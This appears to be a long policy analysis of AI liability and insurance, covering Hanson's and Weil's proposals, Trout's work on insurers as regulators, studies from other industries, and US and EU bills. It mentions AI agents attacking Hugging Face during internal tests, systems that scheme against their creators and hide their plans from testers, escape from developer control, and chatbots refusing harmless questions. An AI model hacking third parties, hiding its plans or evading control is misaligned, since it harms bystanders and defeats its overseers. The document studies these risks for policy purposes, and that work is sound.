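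Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. AI Central reports that they could not absorb thousands of simultaneous claims from the failure of a widely used model. Insurers normally pass part of a large risk to reinsurers, but here a reinsurer would take on the same risk from all of them. CSIS compares the problem to terrorism and pandemics.

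Correlated loss is a better reason for insurers to refuse to cover the users of AI than to refuse to cover its developers. A developer's policy has a limit, and insurers often apply it to everything that follows from a single error. In Trout's example, a company with a $5 million limit per claim has a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits, and its insurer pays at most $5 million in total. An insurer that sold a developer $2 billion of cover would know the most it could lose on that policy, but if it also insured the developer's customers, it might have to pay many of them in the same month. The limit protects the insurer at the expense of the victims, who would have to collect the rest from the developer.

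### When insurers make their clients safer

Shavell showed that insurance can make a company less careful if its insurer can't check on it. In a December 2025 paper, Trout identifies conditions under which insurers' inspections, prices and policy terms are more likely to outweigh this effect, so that insurance reduces harm overall.

- The client is a large company. Inspecting one frontier developer costs much less per dollar of cover than inspecting thousands of small businesses. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than the rest.
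- The possible loss is catastrophic. An insurer can learn from small claims as they come in, but it can't wait for one that might ruin it.
- The insurer specializes in one industry or, better, is a mutual.
- One insurer covers most of the industry, so that it gains from safety research that would otherwise also help its competitors.
- The law is stable and liability is clear. Otherwise the insurer may save more by hiring lawyers than by preventing accidents.

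The evidence for these conditions is suggestive. Insurance against rare, catastrophic pollution seems to have reduced it, while insurance against small, frequent releases has sometimes made them worse. American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts became 30% safer, but they were already safer than average and might have responded more than other drivers would. Insurers have done badly with dangers they never considered. They had not priced in an attack like September 11 or the long business closures during the Covid pandemic.

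Trout then asks which frontier developers would be judgment-proof against a $20 billion liability, the most he thinks anyone can insure. The table gives his answers, based on figures from mid-2025 or earlier.

| Developer | Evidence in 2025 | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars each | Almost certainly |
| xAI | Valued at $80 billion and backed by Elon Musk | Probably |
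| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion but losing billions a year | Only if investors put in more money |
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion | Only if investors put in more money |
| Cohere, Imbue, Mistral, Scale AI | Valued at $1 billion to $13 billion each | Probably not |

The answer for Anthropic has since changed. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites reports that the IPO could value the company at $1.5–2 trillion. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, though IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* notes that this includes changes in the value of financial instruments. A $20 billion judgment would be about 1% of the reported valuation,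 so Anthropic could probably raise the money by selling shares, unless the accident had scared off investors.

Trout now puts more weight on the race for market share and founders' overconfidence than on inability to pay as distortions that insurance could correct at the largest developers. This surprised him, because he and Weil had both treated inability to pay as the main problem. Developers also share a reputation, so one company's disaster would damage all of them, yet each would rather let the others pay for prevention. He cites reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman systems as signs of neglect. He concludes that insurance could do a lot to reduce catastrophic risk from frontier AI but little to reduce everyday failures, which already lose developers customers. He expects the benefit only if the government intervenes,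 because overconfident companies buy too little cover and insurers don't want to sell it.

The $20 billion test measures what insurers can cover, so a developer that passes it may still be unable to pay the damages from a larger catastrophe. Trout hopes that precautions against insurable disasters will also make extinction less likely. Hanson and Weil make a similar assumption about near misses.

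Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Musk would act much differently if their companies each had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If Trout is right, higher premiums wouldn't change their behavior much either. Insurers would have to set conditions, which developers would have to meet because they couldn't legally operate without insurance. Compulsory insurance would then work much like licensing, as one AI safety advocate complained.

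### The record of cyber insurance

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two scholars of insurance law, argued in 2022 that insurers are often poor regulators. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied the argument to AI in 2025, using insurance against hacking as their main example. In Trout's summary of the sceptics' case, insurers may underprice policies to win customers, or settle for safety checklists that change nothing. They also profit from reducing what a client owes, whether or not they reduce the harm.

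After a break-in, some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a written report could help prove negligence. This reduced what the client owed, but it also meant the client learned less about how to prevent the next attack. An insurer that expected a negligence suit over the Hugging Face attack might have tried to stop OpenAI from showing its agents' records to METR and Redwood Research.

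AI companies have signed a voluntary agreement on internal safety controls. David Sacks has suggested that an insurer might sometimes use a problem reported under the agreement to deny executives personal liability cover, according to the Hindustan Times. This would give executives a reason to fix problems they knew about, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting problems.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replied to Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurers have improved. They used to rely on long annual questionnaires, but now they scan clients' systems continuously. They have also agreed to require certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout adds that cyber insurance is profitable, so insurers must be pricing the risk reasonably well overall. But insurers can profit without reducing attacks on their clients,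 as long as premiums cover the claims.

Other accounts of cyber insurance are mixed too. CSIS believes that insurers' demands did more than federal law to determine how companies protected themselves. But it also says that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify what clients told insurers. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) points out that the government regulated more actively after hackers attacked a major American oil pipeline, which makes it hard to tell how much of any improvement insurers caused.

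Trout thinks AI will be easier to insure than hacking in one respect, because hackers change their methods to get around each new defense and most AI failures involve no such opponent. He makes an exception for AI systems that scheme against their creators, but that is the danger Hanson's foom liability is meant to address. An insurer can test a live model cheaply, which is impossible with a nuclear reactor, but a system hiding its plans might pass.

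To address the problem of lawyers, Trout recommends disclosure rules and strict liability, since an insurer gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness if carelessness doesn't affect the claim. This works well for ordinary compensatory damages but less well for Hanson's and Weil's larger awards, because those would depend on disputed facts about how the system failed or how dangerous it was, and insurers would still pay lawyers to fight over them.

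Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI, so it gains if people believe that insurance makes AI safer. He says he finished the research before he joined and that the company didn't pay for it. Not all of his conclusions favor the company. He sees little justification for requiring companies to insure against everyday AI failures, which are mostly what startups in this market cover, and he would have a mutual or a pool of insurers cover catastrophic risk.

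### What a mandate would do

CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports required that insurance, so most of the world's tankers stopped carrying the oil and Iran's exports collapsed.

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far kept training models even though they can't insure against the lawsuits they already face, let alone a catastrophe. A lack of insurance stops a company only when someone with power over it, such as a port, a lender or a large customer, requires proof of cover. Under an insurance mandate, the government would require that proof.

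If Congress required AI developers to carry $2 billion of cover from outside insurers tomorrow, the mandate would act as a ban, because no developer could buy that much cover. Price would not be the obstacle. At the rates Trout expects for smaller policies, that much cover would cost $120–200 million a year, and Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was at least 80 times that.

A mandate might create the missing supply by guaranteeing insurers customers. But if Lewin-Smith is right that the largest developers already want billions of dollars of cover, a lack of customers isn't what holds insurers back. Trout notes that governments had to pressure insurers themselves to cover nuclear power in its early years and terrorism after 2001, and that insurers worked hard to model both risks once they had to cover them.

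Developers could also insure each other through a mutual. Five companies could raise the $2 billion by putting in $400 million each, and they would have a reason to inspect each other because each would lose money if another had an accident. The nuclear industry has such a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It covers only companies that belong to the industry's own safety institute, whose inspections affect their premiums. Trout credits insurers with much of the fall in serious incidents at American plants, but federal inspectors were watching the same plants and could revoke their licenses, so it is uncertain how much the insurers contributed.

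If no insurer or mutual came forward, Congress would have to halt frontier training, suspend the mandate or provide the cover itself. A halt would be hard to sustain against companies worth trillions of dollars, and some people in the industry are already asking for a federal backstop. A mandate could therefore leave taxpayers carrying the risk, unless the law had already set out what developers would pay for federal cover.

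Lawmakers could avoid this by setting the minimum low, perhaps at the $300 million that OpenAI has reportedly bought. But an insurer that saw a 1% chance each year of paying out $300 million would expect to lose only $3 million a year, and would have little reason to spend more than that on checking the developer. The minimum could start at $300 million and rise to $2 billion on fixed dates, which would give developers time to form a mutual insurer. The law would also have to state what happens if developers miss a date, because they would have no reason to hurry if they expected Congress to rescue them.

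## What liability did to safety and innovation in other industries

Texas has already tried an insurance mandate on thousands of companies, most of them tiny. Small oil producers there could previously take a well's profits and then go bankrupt instead of paying to seal it. In June 2001 the legislature passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to hold a bond, a guarantee that an insurer will pay for the cleanup if the producer can't. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) measures the law's effects.

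The state assigns each producer a month for renewing its yearly license, and producers needed a bond from their first renewal after February 2002. Boomhower could therefore compare output between producers that already had a bond and similar producers that didn't need one yet. For outcomes such as producers leaving the industry or leaving wells unsealed, he looked for sudden changes when the rule took effect. The table, based on Boomhower's online appendix, shows the share of long-established producers that left the industry each year.

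| Size of producer | Year before the rule | Year it took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

After the rule, the number of unsealed wells that departing producers left behind fell from about 16 a month to about three, and violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small producers accounted for the improvement, partly because those with the worst records left the market, while large producers' violations hardly changed.

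This is good evidence that companies take too little care when they can't pay for the harm they do, a claim central to Hanson's and Weil's proposals. It also shows that compulsory cover can help. But three-fifths of these producers had revenue below about $250,000 a year, and sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, so insurers could easily cover what the producers could not. A frontier developer whose system did $100 million of harm could pay for it, as the large producers could pay for theirs. If the harm were $100 trillion, the developer would be unable to pay, like the small producers, but no insurer could cover the rest.

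Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, are rarer and more dangerous than most violations. After the law passed, they fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. Compared with the trend in Louisiana, the fall was 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 97%. This fits Hanson's and Weil's hope that precautions against ordinary accidents also prevent worse ones, but the support is weak because Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to companies and so couldn't check whether the newly bonded producers were the ones that improved.

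The public seems to have lost little oil when companies left, though critics of insurance mandates can point to those departures. Output fell by about 5% among the smallest four-fifths of producers, and larger companies with better environmental records took over most of that production. Some of the lost production was high-cost and may have done more harm than good. Losing companies may matter more in AI. Oil is much the same whoever produces it, and Texas still had thousands of producers, whereas a mandate that drove out two of five frontier AI developers would leave three companies in control of the technology.

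### Flat fees and risk-based premiums

A study of underground fuel tanks shows how much the effect of requiring cover depends on the way insurers price it. In 1988, federal rules began requiring gas stations and other tank owners to show that they had at least $1 million of cover per leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that provided this cover at a price that didn't depend on the tank's condition. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund and left owners to buy private insurance.

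Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in Michigan with those in neighboring states that kept their funds. After the switch, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to those states. This meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years and saved roughly $400 million in cleanup costs.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a new tank costs $30,000 and cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 4% to 1%. Cleanup costs an average of $125,000, so an insurer that charges by risk can reduce the premium by $3,750 a year, and the tank pays for itself in eight years. A fund that charges a flat fee gives the owner no discount for the safer tank. Yin and colleagues found that Michigan's insurers gave owners a reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they failed.

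The comparison is fairly reliable. Owners used a state fund wherever one existed, because taxpayers paid much of the cost, so the results don't simply reflect risky owners choosing one kind of insurance. Owners also faced a fine of $11,000 a day for failing to report a suspected leak, which made hiding one expensive.

These results support Trout's criticism of nuclear fees that ignore how safely an operator runs its plant. They also count against basing AI developers' fees on computing power alone. But insurers know things about tanks that have no equivalent for AI systems that escape their owners' control. They can find out a tank's age and whether its walls are bare steel or fiberglass, and the government has estimated about 6,300 new leaks a year nationwide, enough for insurers to learn which tanks leak.

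The Cato Institute presented this study to its readers in *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*, and libertarians have some reason to like it, because private insurers did better than a state fund. But those insurers had customers because the federal government required coverage. Congress had in effect concluded that lawsuits alone would be costly and that small stations could escape them through bankruptcy. The government also set technical standards, including a 1998 deadline for protecting old tanks against corrosion. Yin and colleagues measured what risk-based insurance added to regulation, so they can't tell how well insurance would have worked alone.

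Insurers were also much more willing to cover gas stations than chemical plants. In 1980, Congress passed the Superfund law on cleaning up hazardous waste, and by 1983 at least a dozen insurers were offering pollution cover, backed by a reinsurance pool of more than 40 companies. By the end of 1984, London's reinsurers had withdrawn and only about eight pollution insurers remained worldwide. According to *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, most of the eight covered small sites such as gas stations and dry cleaners, and only two covered the heavy industrial risks most likely to cause a catastrophe. The success with fuel tanks therefore comes from the part of the market that insurers were most willing to serve, while AI developers looking for catastrophic cover are in a position more like that of heavy industry.

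### Moving hazards into small companies

Liability can also make an industry less able to pay damages. A rich company that fears lawsuits can hand its most dangerous work to a small company with few assets and buy the product back. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this in industries whose workers face serious hazards that may not cause disease until many years later. The delay gives companies time to move assets out of reach or to close.

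Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries. They took this as a sign that companies were spinning off hazardous work to protect their assets. The evidence is suggestive, but a count of new companies doesn't show why they were founded. Higher liability might raise prices or change the best size for a firm, and so attract small companies that intend to pay their debts.

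*Accidents Waiting to Happen* provides partly contrary evidence. It compared states and years with and without laws that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste, and found that strict liability made accidental releases of pollution less frequent and less severe. The number of small companies had not necessarily grown, though they may have specialized in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability. The safety result depends on a statistical adjustment, because a state's pollution may influence whether it adopts strict liability. Even so, it supports Hanson and Weil more directly than the Texas study does, because the states changed the liability rule itself.

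Newer research on oil and gas examines what happens when wells are sold. For *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) assembled records on hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells changed operators in a typical year. Low-earning wells were especially likely to be sold, usually to a smaller company. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that five years after a sale, the new owner of an idle well was 5 percentage points less likely to have sealed it than an owner who had kept a similar well.

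Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, since a small company with low costs can run an old well profitably for longer. Wells sold to small companies were more likely to stay in production. But sold wells as a group produced about as much afterwards as unsold ones, so efficiency doesn't easily explain why their owners left more of them unsealed.

After 2001, Texas's small producers were giving up wells to larger companies, which seems to contradict the later study. The most likely reason for the difference is the size of the bond compared with the cost of cleanup. In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho found that bonds in 11 of 13 states were too small to cover the average cost of sealing an abandoned well. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that in the 15 states with nearly all American production, the money set aside covers less than 2%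 of an expected $151.3 billion cleanup bill. Where bonds are that small, a company can still save money by selling an old well to a buyer that will later go bankrupt.

AI developers would have similar opportunities. One could put a risky training run in a subsidiary with few assets, or let a startup sell the agents most likely to cause harm. The cost of training limits the first option, because a company that can afford a frontier run is rarely poor. Running a finished model is much cheaper. Weil would let victims sue every company in the chain, but this helps only if victims can show that the wealthy company was negligent or that its own step was abnormally dangerous. An insurance requirement that applies to the model regardless of who owns it is harder to evade. The oil industry's experience suggests that the required coverage would have to be large relative to the potential harm, and $2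 billion is a very small fraction of the damage from the catastrophes that Hanson and Weil worry about.

### Pilots who could no longer sue

Small planes provide some of the best evidence against extending manufacturers' liability. American makers of private planes used to face lawsuits over aircraft they had built decades earlier. In 1994, Congress barred most claims against them over planes that had fewer than 20 seats and were at least 18 years old. Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

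When a plane turns 18, its owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer, which by then can do little to change the plane's design. Any change in accidents at that point should therefore come from owners and pilots. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) followed a sample of 20,000 planes between 1982 and 2003. After the exemption, pilots flew less often, and less at night. They were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The published estimate is that accidents fell by 13.6%, as reported in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). A rough first calculation had put the fall at 38%.

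Pilots already had a reason to take care, because they could die in a crash. Losing the right to sue need not have made any one of them much more careful, and its effect also includes accidents avoided because people flew less.

For AI, the finding supports Solowey and other critics who want to hold businesses responsible for how they use a model. A brokerage that could make the developer pay for every trading error would have less reason to check the model's work. The finding is much less relevant to foom or the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face hadn't chosen to use OpenAI's agents and had no say in how OpenAI tested them, so it was a bystander, like someone whose house is hit by a plane. The experiment also can't show whether liability makes manufacturers more careful, because it depends on their work already being finished. AI developers, by contrast, can usually monitor, alter or withdraw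 a model after its release, unless they have published its weights.

Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by making new planes expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90% fall in new plane sales to this increase, and calculate that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Blaming liability for nearly all of the fall in sales is a strong claim, but Cessna and Beech did stop making small planes over liability concerns and started again soon after the 1994 law.

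Critics of strict liability could make a similar argument about AI. If liability made new commercial models expensive, customers might keep using older ones with known faults, or download an open-weight model and modify it themselves. That is a danger when the new product is safer than the old one. Someone worried about foom would reply that the newest AI systems are the most dangerous, and that the policy is meant to delay their adoption.

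The aviation and pollution studies conflict less than they seem to. People living near a chemical plant can do little to prevent a spill, so making the plant pay improves safety without making them much less careful. Pilots can do a great deal to prevent a crash, so making the manufacturer pay may make them less careful. Shavell's theory predicts this difference and suggests treating harm to an AI developer's customers differently from harm to bystanders.

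### When defendants take too much care

Liability can encourage precautions that protect the defendant more than the victim. Two studies by Kessler and McClellan, which Helland and Tabarrok cite, found that liability substantially increases defensive medicine, the tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to avoid lawsuits. AI liability might similarly lead chatbots to refuse harmless medical questions, as FIRE expects, or developers to run safety tests just to produce paperwork.

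The comparison with medicine is better evidence against negligence than against strict liability. Malpractice cases usually turn on whether the doctor took reasonable care, so an unnecessary scan can help the doctor in court even if it does nothing for the patient. A strictly liable developer would owe the same compensation however many tests it had run, and would save money only by preventing harm. Weil's punitive damages would restore some of the incentive to run tests for their value in court, because the developer could cite the results to argue that its system had never been very dangerous. Doctors also rarely pay for the extra scan themselves, whereas a developer loses customers if its system refuses too many requests.

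### Research spending

Viscusi and Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* examined how manufacturers' expected liability costs affected their research spending and their introduction of new products. Low to moderate costs encouraged innovation, while very high costs discouraged it. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to the size of the business by 15%, so a company that would have spent $40 million on research would spend $46 million. One plausible reason is that a company facing lawsuits over an old design has more to gain from finding a safer one.

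This result gives some support to both sides. Weil hopes that liability will push developers towards safety research, and moderate liability seems to have had a similar effect in other industries. The critics fear damages large enough to stop useful work, and at very high levels of liability they seem to be right. It is hard to say where AI developers would fall, because companies respond to the cost they expect rather than the largest possible award. If Hanson set F at 4, an accident that met all eight of his conditions could cost $983 billion, but a developer that thought the chance of such an accident was one in a million would expect to pay less than $1 million. If courts also counted everyday mistakes by commercial agents as near misses, at about $160 million each, the expected cost could be ruinous. Defining near misses narrowly therefore matters as much for innovation as the size of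 the penalty.

The companies Viscusi and Moore studied were also paying for past harm that courts could measure. Nobody has studied how damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen would affect research.

### Suppliers and their customers

Lawsuits may do the most damage to innovation at companies that aren't their main target. Makers of medical implants buy polymers (plastics and similar materials) from outside suppliers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studied a sudden rise in those suppliers' risk of being sued. It compared how innovation changed in the affected fields and in others, and found that innovation in implants fell sharply while patenting in polymers, the suppliers' field, showed no significant change.

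A supplier that earns little from a dangerous use of its product can stop selling it for that use. Suppose a polymer maker earns $100,000 a year from implant companies and expects those sales to add $1 million a year in legal costs. It makes more money by dropping these customers and selling to everyone else, even if patients would gain far more than $1 million from the implants.

An AI developer could make the same calculation about a hospital software company that uses its model. A general model has thousands of uses, so the developer might withdraw it from medicine and continue its own research much as before. This possibility supports the critics' worry about benefits that a developer can't charge for. It is also a problem for Trout's rule that victims can sue only the developer, because the rule would concentrate the risk on the supplier. The developer could solve the problem by charging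 medical customers more if they could afford it, but a startup often can't.

However, the risk in the implant study differs from foom. A supplier can avoid lawsuits over implants by refusing to sell to implant makers, but choosing customers carefully doesn't protect a developer whose system escapes during training. If developers owed damages only for Hanson's near misses, they would have less reason to stop selling to hospitals than if they were strictly liable for every medical error.

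A later study suggests liability's effect on innovation can be quite narrow. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo matched lawsuits against leading medical device companies with their new product introductions. After lawsuits over one type of device, both the defendants and other companies making that type introduced fewer new products of that type. Introductions of other types didn't fall, and the companies didn't slow their patenting.

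Liability reduced innovation in the implant study, while in the later study companies kept inventing but launched fewer products. The source of the risk may explain the difference. An implant maker can't easily continue without materials, but a device company facing lawsuits can continue its research and wait to launch. Neither result shows how many of the missing products would have been safe, so the fall in launches could have harmed patients, helped them or done some of both.

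When Weil imagines a developer waiting six months for better safety tools, he is hoping for roughly this combination of fewer launches in the dangerous category and continued research elsewhere. AI systems, unlike heart valves, can do harm before they are sold, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. If liability led AI developers to delay releases while they kept training and testing more powerful systems, much of the danger would remain. Hanson's and Weil's rules would at least apply to harm that begins inside the company, which is where a developer would have to become more careful.

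## Whether legislatures will choose liability over licensing

Weil argues that liability is politically easier to enact than a ban on advanced AI. As of November 2026, no legislature seems to have enacted a ban, Weil's proposal or Hanson's. American states have instead passed milder laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while those close to what companies already did had become law.

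California's SB 1047 is the best-known bill to fail. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), it would have required safety protocols before training, a way to shut models down, and outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for less enforcement before any harm occurred and more deterrence afterwards, which is close to Weil's position. It cautiously approved of the amended version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator that mostly requires disclosure.

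The table lists the main measures that would change what developers owe. None of them seems to require insurance.

| Measure | Status | When a developer would owe damages |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Introduced September 2025 | After careless design or warnings, or if a dangerous defect does harm, however careful the developer was |
| Trump America AI Act, US Senate | Discussion draft, March 2026 | On much the same grounds |
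| AI Agent Accountability Act, US Senate | Announced October 2026 | If its agent hacks someone and it had left out reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act, US House | Draft, October 2026 | More often than now, when its agents harm third parties |
| New Jersey A5607 | In committee, October 2026 | For any injury to a chatbot's user, however careful the developer was |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Introduced February 2026 | For a catastrophe, only if it acted intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published safety documents |
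| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from December 9, 2026 | If a defective product does harm, however careful the developer was |

### Bills that would add liability

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote the *AI LEAD Act*, the most detailed of the American bills. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care over a system's design or warnings, and strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it.

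Under the bill, someone suing over a bad design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which Weil sees as an obstacle in existing product liability law. The bill drops this requirement for "manifestly unreasonable" designs and lets a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. Complying with safety regulations would not automatically protect the developer from liability.

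This is still much narrower than Weil's proposal, which would make developers pay for harm from an advanced model even if no one could find a defect. The strict liability clause also applies only to systems that a developer has sold or distributed, so it would be hard to use against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Dickinson Wright notes that the attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

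The AI LEAD Act deals with judgment-proof developers without requiring insurance. If the developer is insolvent or a court can't reach it, the victim can collect from the business that used the system. Suppose a hospital uses a startup's model, a defect in the model causes $20 million of harm, and the startup is bankrupt. The hospital could owe all of it. That gives hospitals a reason to buy only from developers that have money or insurance, so the Act might create some of the demand for insurance that a mandate would create. But it does nothing for a bystander hurt by a system that no business was using.

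Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, included similar claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties in a nearly 300-page draft bill, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Her draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, whereas Thierer wants Congress to extend that law's protection to AI tools.

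The attack on Hugging Face led Hawley to write a second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy. Federal hacking law generally requires intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agents were doing. According to MeriTalk, the bill would make someone who knowingly runs an agent liable if it recklessly caused hacking damage. Recklessness means consciously taking a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than carelessness. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

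The test for developers is therefore close to negligence. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny knowing about that ability, and a case under this bill would probably depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Under strict liability, the court would not have to decide that. But Murphy says the heads of AI companies could also face prison under the bill, and most people would object to imprisoning an executive who had taken every reasonable precaution.

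On October 7, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hanson and Weil are most concerned with third parties such as Hugging Face.

New Jersey's A5607 has a stricter standard but protects fewer people. Landes's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* quotes a clause that makes a chatbot's provider liable for "any injury to a user", even if the provider took all reasonable care. A teenager harmed by a chatbot's advice could sue under this clause, but a company attacked by an AI agent could not. The bill passed one Assembly committee on October 19 and moved to another. Many of the states' other 2026 liability bills also address everyday harms. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance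 Risk* lists sexual deepfakes, AI companions and chatbot disclosures among their subjects.

The bills Weil worked on in Rhode Island and New York are closer to his own proposal, but neither seems to have become law. They would also enact only part of it, because they cover strict liability but not punitive damages for risking a catastrophe. Nobody seems to have introduced a bill based on Hanson's formula.

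### Bills that would limit liability

Other lawmakers would protect developers from lawsuits in return for openness. The best example is Illinois SB 3444, which OpenAI supported. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls liability a "stick" and such immunity a "carrot".

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill, would shield frontier developers from liability for a "critical harm" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published and followed a safety protocol and published a report when they released the model. A critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve either a weapon of mass destruction or an AI system that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

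Suppose an AI agent attacks several banks on its own because its developer was careless but not reckless. The banks can sue for negligence if the attack does $900 million of damage, but if it does $1.1 billion, the developer owes nothing as long as it has published the required documents and followed its protocol. Hanson wants damages to rise steeply as an accident gets closer to a catastrophe, whereas this bill would remove them at about the point where an accident becomes catastrophic.

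By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm would make developers strictly liable for harm above almost the same threshold. It would also void contracts that make other companies cover what a frontier developer owes under the bill.

The threat of losing SB 3444's protection would give developers an incentive to keep their safety promises. But as introduced, the bill only lists the topics a protocol must cover and sets no minimum standard for the precautions, so developers would do best to promise little.

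Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed the RISE Act in 2025. It would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers disclosed enough about how their systems worked. An early version of California's SB 813 offered similar protection in return for private certification.

### Audits and the power to stop a model

Lawmakers have had more success with rules that leave liability unchanged. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, which California and New York considered but dropped from their own laws. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the state laws cap penalties at $1–3 million. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 50 minutes in the first half of 2026, so fines of this size are a weak deterrent.

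Those fines also don't compensate victims, who would still have to bring an ordinary lawsuit. The required documents could help them do so. If a developer promised to monitor its agents and an auditor found that it hadn't, the victim would have useful evidence of carelessness.

In Congress, Trahan and the Republican representative Jay Obernolte have taken up the same approach. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. They later split the draft into separate bills and introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act. The government would license the organizations that check developers, rather than the models. But WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic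 risk".

According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models for a period of three years. Hujber notes that it would have left common-law claims alone, so a state judge could still have declared advanced AI abnormally dangerous, though Weil doesn't expect that. Weil prefers a state statute imposing strict liability for training a model, but such a statute would have been more likely to be overridden, because a court might have treated it as a rule about how companies build models.

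Anthropic has written its own bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says it would require tests, published safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model if there was a near-term risk that it would kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or do damage costing over $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That list does not include lawsuits for damages, so victims would apparently keep whatever rights to sue they have now.

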